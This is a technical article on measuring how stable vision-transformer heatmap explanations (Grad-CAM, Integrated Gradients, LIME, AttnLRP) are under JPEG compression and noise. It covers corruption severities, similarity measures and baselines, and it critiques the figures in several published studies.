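| 1 | 25 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

On mid-grey pixels, shot noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09 at the lowest severity and 0.41 at the highest, close to the Gaussian values. The impulse shares apply to each colour channel separately, so at severity 5 about 61% of pixels have at least one wrong channel.

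"Severity 5" refers to different settings in the editions for small images. For images of 32 pixels or less, the code stops at JPEG quality 40 and a Gaussian noise standard deviation of 0.10. The most severe compression in these editions is milder than the least severe compression on full-size images.

ImageNet-C covers only heavy compression, so a finding could fail at every one of its severities and still hold for the photographs that most people send each other. The default quality in libjpeg is 75. Ehrlich's team, which tested convolutional networks, used qualities from 10 to 90 in steps of 10. They considered images above 90 nearly identical to the originals and thought little information remained below 10.

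Studies of explanations have often used a single strength of compression or noise. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested heatmaps for ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks at JPEG quality 40 and with Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.15. Their compression is milder than any in ImageNet-C, but their noise falls between severities 2 and 3. If heatmaps change less under the compression than under the noise, the reason may be that the compression was weaker. They name the single strength as a limitation and suggest testing a range.

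They also describe quality 40 as aggressive compression. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls quality 5 aggressive, and the vision transformers it tests lose about 30% to 66% of their accuracy at that setting. For a base value of 16, the quantisation step is 20 at quality 40 and 160 at quality 5.

The smallest noise values come from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024). *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* adds Gaussian noise to an image and then removes it with a denoising model, as part of a method for making attention maps more stable. It tries standard deviations from 4/255 to 12/255, with 8/255 as the default. The method is tested against adversarial perturbations, and the default limit on how much these can change any pixel value is also 8/255. Neither the noise level nor the perturbation limit shows how attention maps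 respond to ordinary camera noise.

| Source | What the setting is for | JPEG quality | Gaussian σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | testing accuracy | 25 to 7 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | testing accuracy of convolutional networks | 90 to 10 | none |
| *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* | testing accuracy of vision transformers | 5 | none |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | testing heatmap stability | 40 | 0.15 |
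| Hu and colleagues | smoothing as part of a method | none | 0.016 to 0.047 |

The noise in the heatmap test is almost ten times as strong as the weakest smoothing noise, and the strongest ImageNet-C noise is 24 times as strong. Saying that an explanation "is robust to noise" therefore means very little without stating how strong the noise was.

### Making the corrupted copies

Testers should add noise before normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values for the model. Models trained on ImageNet commonly subtract an average and divide by about 0.225, so noise of 0.15 added after that step amounts to only 0.034 on the original pixel scale. Some ViT checkpoints divide by 0.5 instead, which makes the same noise equivalent to 0.075. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar normalise after corrupting the image so that the strength of each corruption is measured on the original pixel scale.

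Whether to compress images before or after resizing them depends on what the test is meant to imitate. Ehrlich and colleagues compress the full photograph before cropping it, as would happen in a system that receives JPEG files from users. They argue that the reverse order causes an unrealistically large loss of quality. Resizing also weakens noise. Halving an image's width and height by averaging squares of four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise. ImageNet-C images are already 224 by 224 pixels in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, so the damage reaches the model at close to full strength. Compressing before resizing suits a claim about users' photographs, while a controlled experiment on blocks and patches is better done at the model's input size.

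It is better to test each corruption at several severities than at one. JPEG qualities of 90, 75, 50, 25 and 10 would range from barely visible damage to heavy damage, and Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.26 would range from weak to strong. Reporting how much the pixels changed, for example as the root-mean-square difference from the clean image, makes it easier to compare compression with noise. Corruptions that change the pixels equally may not harm the model equally, but readers can use this measure to spot cases where one corruption was simply much stronger.

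JPEG compression gives the same result every time with the same software and settings. Noise doesn't, so a single noisy copy may be unusually kind or unkind to an explanation. Suppose a tester measures *N* images with *R* noise draws each. If $v_b$ is the variance between images and $v_w$ the variance between draws on one image, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(v_b+\frac{v_w}{R}\right)$$

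More noise draws reduce only the second term. Adding images usually helps more than adding draws when the claim is about photographs in general, but a claim about one photograph, such as the beagle, requires repeated draws. The tester should average the draws for each image first, because noisy copies of the same photograph are not independent samples.

For accuracy tests, the ImageNet-C instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, instead strongly recommend using the saved image files over corrupting images in memory, so that everyone evaluates on the same images. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but an explanation test needs fresh random draws and noise without the extra JPEG damage. Recording the random seeds and saving the copies in a lossless format such as PNG would still let everyone use the same images. Every model and heatmap method should then get the same copies.

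Each corrupted copy should also stay paired with its own clean original. Otherwise, a difference between two averages may come from different photographs. This can happen by accident when the tester drops images whose predicted class has changed. Fewer images usually remain at higher severity, and they are probably the easier ones, so explanations can appear more stable as the damage gets worse. The tester can avoid this by comparing severities only on images that kept their class at every severity, though the result then applies only to those easier images.

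Most tests corrupt the whole image. Corrupting single patches can show where a finding is vulnerable, for example whether noise on the background changes a heatmap as much as noise on a dog's face, or whether a noisy patch receives less attention. For compression, the tester can compress the whole 224-pixel image and paste one 16-pixel patch from the compressed copy into the clean one. The pasted patch contains complete luminance blocks, and its edges match the token boundaries, so no token mixes clean and compressed pixels.

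However, patch-wise and whole-image results at the same severity are hard to compare. One patch is 1/196 of the image, so its noise would need a standard deviation 14 times as large to match the total squared change of whole-image noise. A standard deviation of 0.15 would have to become 2.1, which clipping makes impossible.

### Photographs that are already JPEGs

ImageNet and COCO, another standard collection of photographs, consist of JPEG files, usually of reasonable quality according to Ehrlich and colleagues. The "clean" images in most tests have therefore already lost some detail, so these tests measure the effect of compressing them further.

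The effect of a second compression depends on the first. In the worked example, compressing at quality 40 turned 37 into 40. Compressing again at quality 40 changes nothing, because the value 40 is an exact multiple of the step. Compressing again at quality 50, which is supposed to be gentler, gives 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3 and turns the value into 48. This is further from 37 than the result of compressing once at either quality. Resizing between the two compressions makes the outcome harder to predict.

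A finding that holds on ImageNet photographs at quality 90 has passed a weak test, because the photographs may already have been compressed more heavily. The tester can check how heavily by reading the quantisation steps in each JPEG file. The file does not record the quality number, but it must contain these steps because the decoder needs them. For a baseline without any compression, the tester needs photographs from a camera's raw files or another lossless source.

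## Measuring how much a heatmap changes

A heatmap method produces one map for a clean photograph and another for its corrupted copy, and a similarity measure expresses how alike the two maps are as a number. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* that no measure has become standard. The common measures can lead to completely different conclusions about the same two maps.

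### Ranks and top patches

Suppose a heatmap has only six patches, and noise changes their scores as follows.

| Patch | Clean score | Noisy score | Clean rank | Noisy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.16 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 0.04 | 0.07 | 6 | 6 |

Spearman rank correlation detects changes in the order of the scores. If patch $i$ moves by $D_i$ places between the two rankings and each map has $n$ patches, then, as long as there are no ties,

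$$\rho=1-\frac{6}{n^3-n}\sum_i D_i^2$$

Four patches have moved by one place, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Only the order of the scores matters, so Patch A's 30% loss affects the correlation only because it dropped the patch to second place.

Top-*k* Jaccard overlap detects changes in which patches score highest. It takes the *k* highest-scoring patches of each map and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. At *k* = 1, one map has A and the other has B, so the overlap is 0. At *k* = 2, both maps have A and B, so the overlap is 1. At *k* = 3, the maps share A and B but differ over C and D, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. A tester who chose *k* after seeing the maps could choose among very different results, so *k* should be fixed in advance, preferably at several values.

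Papers also use the same names for different formulas. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines top-*k* intersection as the share of the top *k* features that overlap, which gives 0.67 instead of 0.5 at *k* = 3. It also defines Kendall's rank correlation as the share of pairs in the same order, which is 13 of 15 here, or 0.87. The usual version subtracts the two reversed pairs and gives 0.73. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by absolute score, so evidence against a class ranks as high as equally strong evidence for it.

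The gap between Spearman and top-*k* overlap can be much wider on a real map, because most of ViT-B/16's 196 patches usually show background. If the top ten patches swap places with the next ten, Spearman is 0.998 but the top-10 overlap is 0. If the top 20 patches keep their ranks and the other 176 are shuffled randomly, Spearman drops to about 0.28 but the top-20 overlap is 1. The second change hardly matters for a finding such as "the model recognises the dog by its face".

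### Position and shape

Spearman and top-*k* overlap ignore where patches are, so a hot spot that moves to the next patch can score the same as one that jumps across the image. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps window by window and detects changes in their local pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2m_1m_2+c_1}{m_1^2+m_2^2+c_1}\times\frac{2v_{12}+c_2}{v_1+v_2+c_2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average scores in the window, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the scores, and $v_{12}$ is their covariance. The constants prevent division by zero. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use windows of 11 by 11 pixels, with $c_1=0.01^2$ and $c_2=0.03^2$, and first stretch each map separately to the range 0 to 1. This stretching hides any overall weakening, so a map whose scores have all halved gets a perfect result.

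SSIM also depends heavily on the texture of the maps. If two maps are each zero except for one square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the squares are well apart, only about 7% of the windows touch either square. All other windows are blank in both maps and score 1, so the average SSIM is at least 0.93 even though the maps highlight entirely different regions.

Conversely, a low SSIM for a grainy method such as Integrated Gradients may reflect the graininess of its maps more than any change in what the model uses. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that statistically unrelated random maps get very small SSIM values, because their covariance is zero while their variances are not.

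Repetto and colleagues propose a measure that compares small regions. Convolution density agreement has three steps:

1. Replace each value with the average of the 3 by 3 pixels around it.
2. Divide each map by its total, so that its values sum to 1.
3. Subtract the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two maps from 1. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

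If two maps each have a single bright pixel and those pixels are neighbours, the unsmoothed maps have an agreement of 0. Smoothing turns each bright pixel into a block of nine, six of which overlap, and raises the agreement to 0.67. But if the bright pixel moves by three pixels, the agreement is 0 even after smoothing, and a patch of ViT-B/16 is 16 pixels wide. For maps with one score per patch, smoothing over neighbouring patches would make more sense.

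The second step works only with positive values, so Repetto and colleagues discard the negative ones. A region that changes from supporting the class to counting against it therefore disappears from the map.

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Six-patch result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | reordering anywhere in the map | size of scores, position | 0.886 |
| Top-*k* Jaccard | replacement of leading patches | order within the top *k*, everything below it | 0, 1 and 0.5 |
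| SSIM | changes in local pattern | overall weakening, if each map is stretched first | 0.85 |
| Density agreement | movement of importance between regions | very small shifts, negative evidence | 0.98 |

The SSIM result treats the six patches as one window, and the density result leaves out the smoothing because the patches have no layout.

The choice of measure can change which heatmap method looks most stable. Repetto and colleagues compared AttnLRP and LibraGrad on JPEG-compressed skin images. For all four transformers they tested, LibraGrad was more stable when measured by density agreement, but AttnLRP was more stable when measured by SSIM.

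### Pairs whose predicted class has changed

If noise changes the prediction from "beagle" to "basset", the two heatmaps explain different predictions, so Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar score only the pairs whose top class is unchanged. Repetto and colleagues corrupted every test image and apparently didn't filter the pairs this way for JPEG and noise. Compression reduced their ViT's accuracy on skin images from 93% to 80%, so without this filter, at least 13% of the pairs included in its average have different predicted classes.

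Some methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, can explain any chosen class. A tester could compute the "beagle" map for both the original and the noisy image and keep every pair, but when the model no longer predicts "beagle" on the noisy image, that image's map doesn't explain the model's prediction.

A filtered score is hard to interpret without the retention rate. The supplement by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar lists these rates for ViT-B/16, with noise at a standard deviation of 0.15:

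| Dataset | Gaussian noise | JPEG quality 40 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.0% | below 0.1% |
| COCO | 76.7% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, enlarged) | 29.2% | below 0.1% |

The JPEG figure for ImageNet is very hard to believe. Other vision transformers kept at least a third of their accuracy at quality 5, a far heavier compression, so a processing fault seems more likely than a changed prediction on nearly every photograph. With 40,000 ImageNet photographs, a rate below 0.1% would also leave fewer than 40 pairs, but the main paper reports that every score is based on at least 553.

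An average can hide this problem. The main paper gives a mean retention of 63.3% for ImageNet, which matches the supplement's figures for rotation and noise alone. The mean over all five corruptions is about 25%. Retention should therefore appear next to every score, separately for each model, corruption and severity.

The filter also has flaws, because it checks only whether the top class changes. It keeps a photograph whose "beagle" probability falls from 0.95 to 0.35 if "beagle" is still the most likely class, but drops one where "beagle" falls from 0.41 to 0.39 and "basset" becomes more likely. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that their filter ignores falling confidence and suggest limiting how far confidence may change. Plotting heatmap similarity against the change in confidence would give the same information without a cut-off.

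Because the surviving images are probably the easier ones, the filter can also distort comparisons between models. A model that keeps 36% of its predictions and one that keeps 73% are scored on different sets of photographs, and the weaker model may get the easier set. The remedy, as with severities, is to compare the models only on photographs where both kept their predictions.

### Two traps with transformer heatmaps

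Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarge every map to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 values, and measure overlap among the top 100. One patch of ViT-B/16 covers 768 values, so the top 100 amount to about an eighth of a patch.

Grad-CAM produces only 196 scores on this model, and enlarging the heatmap fills in the other values by blending neighbouring scores. The top 100 values usually cluster around the highest-scoring patch. If another patch narrowly overtakes it, the cluster moves and the overlap can fall to 0. Comparing the top 100 values is therefore nearly the same as testing at *k* = 1, where the six-patch example also scored 0.

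For transformers, it is better to average the heatmap within each of the 196 patches and measure the overlap between the top *k* patches in each map. The top 10 patches cover about 5% of the image. Two random rankings would have a top-10 overlap of about 0.03 but a top-98 overlap of about 0.33, so a larger *k* needs a higher score to show more than chance agreement. Averaging also removes much of the pixel-level graininess from Integrated Gradients, making its comparison with Grad-CAM fairer. The averaged scores can't support claims about detail smaller than a patch.

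*Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) also ranks regions instead of pixels. It divides each clean image into areas of similar appearance, keeps those areas fixed for the corrupted copies, and compares the rankings by rank-biased overlap. This measure averages the overlap at every depth of the two lists, with each weight 0.9 times the one before, so the result doesn't depend on a single *k*. The six-patch maps score about 0.87 if the lists count as agreeing from the sixth place on.

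Rescaling Spearman can also mislead. To put it on the same range as their other measures, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar convert it to (ρ + 1)/2. Reversed maps then score 0, but unrelated maps score 0.5, which is easy to mistake for moderate stability. The average of SSIM, rescaled Spearman and top-*k* overlap can't fall much below 0.17 for unrelated maps, even if the other two measures are zero. For the six patches, this average is 0.60 with *k* = 1, 0.93 with *k* = 2 and 0.76 with *k* = 3.

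The authors appear to have misread their own rescaled scores. LIME hides random sets of image regions and fits a simple model to the predictions. The authors describe its importance rankings as comparatively well preserved, with a Spearman score of 0.58 on ImageNet across ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks. The printed averages are consistent only if 0.58 is the rescaled value, which makes the actual correlation about 0.16.

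### Baselines

An SSIM of 0.75 might be good or bad, depending on the typical SSIM between maps that should differ and between maps that should match.

The similarity score between heatmaps of two different clean images serves as a floor. It is rarely zero, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and many heatmaps share a central blob. If $s$ is the score between heatmaps of the clean and corrupted versions of the same image, and $b$ is the score for different images, then $(s-b)/(1-b)$ is how far the method got from the floor to a perfect score of 1, as a fraction. A score of 0.75 becomes 0.72 if the floor is 0.10, and only 0.17 if the floor is 0.70.

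For methods that involve chance, the similarity between repeated runs on the same image is a ceiling for the similarity between clean and degraded copies. LIME, for example, can give two different maps of the same clean photograph. If two such runs have a similarity of 0.60, then a similarity of 0.58 between a clean and a noisy copy means that the noise had almost no effect beyond the usual variation between runs. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) use the spread of scores between runs to find how far down a ranking the order stays reliable. That depth is a sensible upper limit for *k*. Integrated Gradients with a fixed reference image needs no such ceiling, because repeating it gives the same map.

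Comparison with a model whose weights have been randomised shows how much of the similarity between heatmaps comes from the image alone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. It tested convolutional networks and a small MLP, but no transformers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient, stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomised. The ranking of their absolute scores also stayed similar, but the correlation of their signed scores fell to zero almost at once. If the randomised model's map is as similar to the original map as the trained model's map of the noisy photograph is, the similarity score is no evidence that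 the explanation of the trained model survived the noise.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) extends the same test to transformers, using HiT, a model built to give patch-level explanations. Randomising the final linear layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves. The baseline therefore has to use the same measure as the main result.

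Binder and colleagues warn that some similarity can remain after randomisation. When they randomised only the upper layers of a convolutional network, plain areas such as a lake or grass stayed unimportant, because the intact lower layers already responded weakly to them. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed correlated with the original scores, because skip connections carry information around that layer. A vision transformer has such a connection around every block, so randomising the whole model is a cleaner baseline than randomising one block.

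None of the similarity measures shows whether a heatmap is informative about the model. A method that drew the same blob in the middle of every image would be perfectly stable under any corruption, but its heatmaps would contain no information about the model. The different-images baseline reveals this problem because the method's heatmaps for different images would also have a similarity of 1.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. In examples from Sarkar and colleagues, the method EigenCAM gives nearly the same map whether or not the corruption changed the predicted class. They try to penalise this by multiplying consistency by responsiveness. Consistency is the median rank-biased overlap for pairs whose predicted class stayed the same. Responsiveness measures how well the overlap separates those pairs from pairs whose class changed, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

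Multiplying consistency by responsiveness doesn't prevent a heatmap that never changes from scoring well. With enough regions, such a map would score about 1 for consistency and 0.5 for responsiveness, giving a product of about 0.5. None of the six methods tested on a vision transformer reached 0.5 in the main results. Reporting the two scores separately would reveal the constant map.

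## How stable heatmaps of vision transformers have proved

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar have made the best measurement so far of how noise affects a vision transformer's heatmaps. They added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs and made heatmaps for the predictions of ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM maps changed least and LIME maps changed most. Their JPEG results for the same model are close to unusable. Other researchers have tested medical images, very small changes to the image, or only methods related to Grad-CAM, and they disagree about whether Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients is more stable. Much of that disagreement seems to come from how they measure similarity between heatmaps.

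### Gaussian noise on ViT-B/16

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared four heatmap methods on ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks. Besides Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME, they tested GradientSHAP, which resembles Integrated Gradients but takes the gradient at randomly sampled points. Their composite score is the average of SSIM, rescaled Spearman correlation and top-100 overlap, computed only for images that kept their top class. With noise at a standard deviation of 0.15, ViT-B/16 got these scores:

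| Dataset | Retention | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.626 | 0.570 |
| COCO | 76.7% | 0.849 | 0.755 | 0.647 | 0.413 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 0.598 | 0.470 | 0.463 | 0.287 |

The ImageNet row is the most trustworthy because it covers about 29,000 photographs and the model's 1,000 classes are ImageNet's own. For COCO, the testers replaced the classifier with a new layer of 80 outputs without further training. That layer was apparently still random, so a heatmap for one of its outputs doesn't explain how the model recognizes any object. For CIFAR-10, they enlarged tiny images sevenfold and kept the ImageNet classes, which don't fit the images.

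All three datasets give the same order of methods, but on the transformer the lead of Grad-CAM over Integrated Gradients is small. On ImageNet with the same noise, the four networks compare as follows:

| Network | Retention | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.0% | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.054 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.1% | 0.877 | 0.642 | 0.235 |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.5% | 0.915 | 0.642 | 0.273 |
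| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 71.3% | 0.897 | 0.613 | 0.284 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that the choice of heatmap method matters more for stability than the choice of network, and their overall averages support this. In this condition, however, Integrated Gradients scores 0.155 higher on ViT-B/16 than on ConvNeXt-Tiny, and switching to Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 would add just over a third as much. Someone who works only with ViT-B/16 therefore has much less reason to prefer Grad-CAM than the overall averages suggest.

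Two of their other general statements are also false for the transformer. They say that Grad-CAM scored above 0.85 under noise for every network on ImageNet, but it scored 0.822 on ViT-B/16. They also say that Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP never differ by more than 0.05, but for the transformer they differ by 0.142. Random sampling may cause part of that difference, since GradientSHAP can produce different maps for the same clean image. The testers didn't measure how much its maps vary between runs.

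It's less clear why Integrated Gradients does so well on the transformer. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from black, and noise changes those distances equally for all four networks. The advantage must therefore come from steadier gradients, a difference in which photographs kept their class, or the texture of the maps. The difference in photographs is probably a minor factor, because all four networks kept between 70% and 73% of them. The supplement lists only composite scores for each network, so readers can't tell whether the transformer's advantage lies in the positions, the ranking or the top pixels.

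The Grad-CAM scores have a more serious uncertainty. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar applied the method to the final encoder block of ViT-B/16. The classifier uses only the class token, so changing a patch token after that block can't affect the class score, and the gradient for every patch is exactly zero. Depending on how the software treats the class token, Grad-CAM would produce either a blank map or one that weights the patches by the class token's gradient, which doesn't measure their influence. Sarkar and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the activations just before the last attention step, when the patches can still influence the class token. If Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used the block's output instead, their Grad-CAM stability score for the transformer tells us little about a properly computed map.

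### Why the JPEG scores are unreliable

At JPEG quality 40, the reported scores for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet are 0.852 for Grad-CAM, 0.589 for Integrated Gradients, 0.531 for GradientSHAP and 0.460 for LIME. These scores are less reassuring than they look, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's retention rates imply that they come from fewer than 40 photographs, and the JPEG scores for CIFAR-10 from fewer than 10 images.

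Two other corruptions have the same problem as JPEG. According to the supplement by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, every network changed its prediction on more than 99.9% of ImageNet photographs when they were shifted sideways by 20 pixels or made 1.5 times as bright. Yet ResNet-50 kept its prediction on 58.8% of photographs after a rotation of 15 degrees. The main paper suggests the black strip left by the shift confuses the networks, but rotation leaves black corners too. It also suggests that compression alters the overall distribution of brightness more than noise does, which is hard to accept at quality 40. The processing fault suspected for JPEG may therefore affect all three corruptions, though the published numbers aren't enough to prove it.

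The ImageNet retention rate isn't the only doubtful average in the main paper:

- It gives an average retention of 34.5% for noise and 30.9% for rotation. The supplement's figures average 55.8% and 49.3%. The rotation figure matches exactly if one counts all four ImageNet entries as zero.
- It gives Grad-CAM an average stability of 0.722 on ImageNet, although the lowest average it reports for any single network is 0.790.

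These problems give no specific reason to doubt the individual noise scores in the supplement, whose retention rates are plausible, but they make the main paper's comparison of corruption types worth little. JPEG appears to be the mildest type there, at 0.576 against 0.557 for brightness and noise combined, but apart from one network on COCO, the JPEG figure comes from a handful of images.

The exception is ResNet-50, which kept its top class on 11.7% of compressed COCO photographs, or up to about 3,500 images. For this model, Grad-CAM scored 0.662 and Integrated Gradients 0.405. However, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and its classifier was apparently untrained. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 kept its top class on 0.3% of the photographs, or at most about 90.

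Checking the retention rate would take little work and no heatmaps. Someone could compress a few hundred ImageNet photographs at JPEG quality 40 and count how often ViT-B/16's prediction changes. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar have also published their code and the scores for each image.

### Compressed and noisy medical images

Repetto and colleagues provide much more evidence on transformers and JPEG, but for medical images. They trained eight networks, four of them transformers, on photographs of skin lesions, scans of the retina and chest X-rays. They corrupted every test image with JPEG compression, speckle noise or reduced contrast, using the default settings of an existing set of medical corruptions. They don't report the JPEG quality or noise strength, so their results can't be placed on the same scale as those of the other studies.

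The transformer heatmaps came from two methods, AttnLRP and Grad-CAM++ with LibraGrad gradients. AttnLRP passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer by rules adapted to attention. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the channels differently, and LibraGrad changes how gradients flow backwards through a transformer. The table gives the results for the standard ViT base model, whose accuracy on clean images was 93% for skin and retina and 94% for chest.

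| Images | Corruption | Accuracy | AttnLRP, density | LibraGrad, density | AttnLRP, SSIM | LibraGrad, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | JPEG | 80% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Skin | speckle | 79% | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Skin | contrast | 92% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Retina | JPEG | 90% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Retina | speckle | 88% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
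| Retina | contrast | 91% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Chest | JPEG | 97% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Chest | speckle | 83% | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Chest | contrast | 92% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

"Density" is the density agreement described in the last section. LibraGrad is more stable by that measure in eight of the nine rows, while AttnLRP is more stable by SSIM in eight and ties in the ninth. This split on compressed skin images mostly holds for the other images and for speckle noise. Across all four transformers, with JPEG and speckle noise, LibraGrad has the higher density agreement in 20 of 24 comparisons, and AttnLRP has the higher SSIM in 18.

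On average, AttnLRP preserves pixel detail better and LibraGrad preserves regions better, but this does not hold reliably for a particular model and dataset. AttnLRP usually has the higher SSIM, but with speckle noise on chest X-rays it scores 0.45 to LibraGrad's 0.59 on PiT, a transformer that merges its tokens as it goes deeper. On compressed retina scans, AttnLRP scores higher than LibraGrad on both measures for three of the four transformers.

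Density agreement is also hard to interpret on its own. Two unrelated maps whose pixels all have random positive scores from an exponential distribution already agree at about 0.72 before any smoothing. If a random half of the pixels in each map are zero instead, the agreement falls to about 0.36. The score for unrelated maps thus depends heavily on how sparse they are, and Repetto and colleagues don't compare maps of different images to measure it. An AttnLRP score of 0.59 might therefore indicate considerable similarity or almost none.

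A model's accuracy on corrupted images is a poor guide to the stability of its heatmaps, so testing accuracy can't replace testing the heatmaps. On retina scans, JPEG compression lowered the ViT's accuracy to 90%, and reduced contrast lowered it to 91%. Yet AttnLRP's density agreement was 0.84 after compression and only 0.62 after contrast reduction.

Repetto and colleagues conclude that natural noise can change explanations significantly even when predictions stay the same. Their data don't establish this for JPEG and speckle noise, because the averages seem to include images whose predicted class changed. The reduced-contrast results support the conclusion better because accuracy fell by at most two points, although more predictions could have changed if newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

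They also attacked the heatmaps with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value, computed to disrupt the map without changing the predicted class. On 100 skin images, AttnLRP maps of the ViT kept an SSIM of 0.95 and a density agreement of 0.87. Under JPEG compression, these figures were 0.76 and 0.59. The attack tests the worst case only among changes of the size it allows, and ordinary compression may change the pixels much more. Part of the gap may also come from predictions that changed in the JPEG set. Still, passing such an attack doesn't show that a heatmap method is stable under JPEG compression.

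### When Grad-CAM comes out less stable

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested 11 methods on ImageNet and reached the opposite ranking for a transformer. Their stability measure is called sensitivity. It searches for the small change *e* to the image that moves the heatmap *g* furthest:

$$\text{SENS}(x)=\max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le r}\lVert g(x+e)-g(x)\rVert$$

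Lower values mean greater stability. The changes stay within a small radius *r*, so the test resembles adding very faint noise more than applying JPEG compression. It used correctly classified images from a sample of 5,000.

| Method | ViT-Base | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.152 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| Plain gradient | 0.336 | 0.351 | 0.477 |
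| Grad-CAM | 0.400 | 0.299 | 0.575 |
| Occlusion | 0.467 | 0.494 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.897 | 0.814 | 0.773 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the score drops. Grad-CAM is clearly less stable than Integrated Gradients on ViT-Base and ResNet-50, but slightly more stable on CLIP's image encoder, which is a transformer like ViT-Base.

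The ViT-Base result is unlikely to be due to chance. Guided Backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLU activations, which a standard ViT doesn't use, so on this model it should give the same result as the plain gradient. Their sensitivities are 0.338 and 0.336, respectively. Random variation in the test therefore appears to be around 0.002, far below the difference of 0.144 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

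The measure is a more likely reason. Sensitivity is a distance that adds up the changes over all pixels. Suppose a grainy map of 224 by 224 pixels has 100 scattered pixels that score 1, and the rest score 0. If all 100 move to new places, the map shares no important pixels with the original, and the distance is √200, or about 14. If a broad blob covering a quarter of the image instead fades from a score of 1 to 0.8 without moving, the distance is about 22. By this measure the second map changed more, though it still marks the same region.

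The same reversal happens within the medical study. For ResNet-50 on compressed skin images, Repetto and colleagues report a distance of 17.4 for Integrated Gradients and 32.7 for Grad-CAM, which makes Integrated Gradients seem more stable. But SSIM favors Grad-CAM, at 0.71 against 0.22 for Integrated Gradients. The two measures disagree in the same way for the other three convolutional networks. For the ViT, the distance is 11.7 for AttnLRP and 71.2 for LibraGrad, a gap that probably reflects the breadth of the LibraGrad maps as much as their instability.

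Which kind of measure is appropriate depends on how the heatmap is used. Distance is appropriate if a program adds up heatmap scores inside an outline, because a fading blob lowers the total. For a finding such as "the model recognises the dog by its face", the blob's strength matters little compared with its position, so Grad-CAM's large distances are not a great concern.

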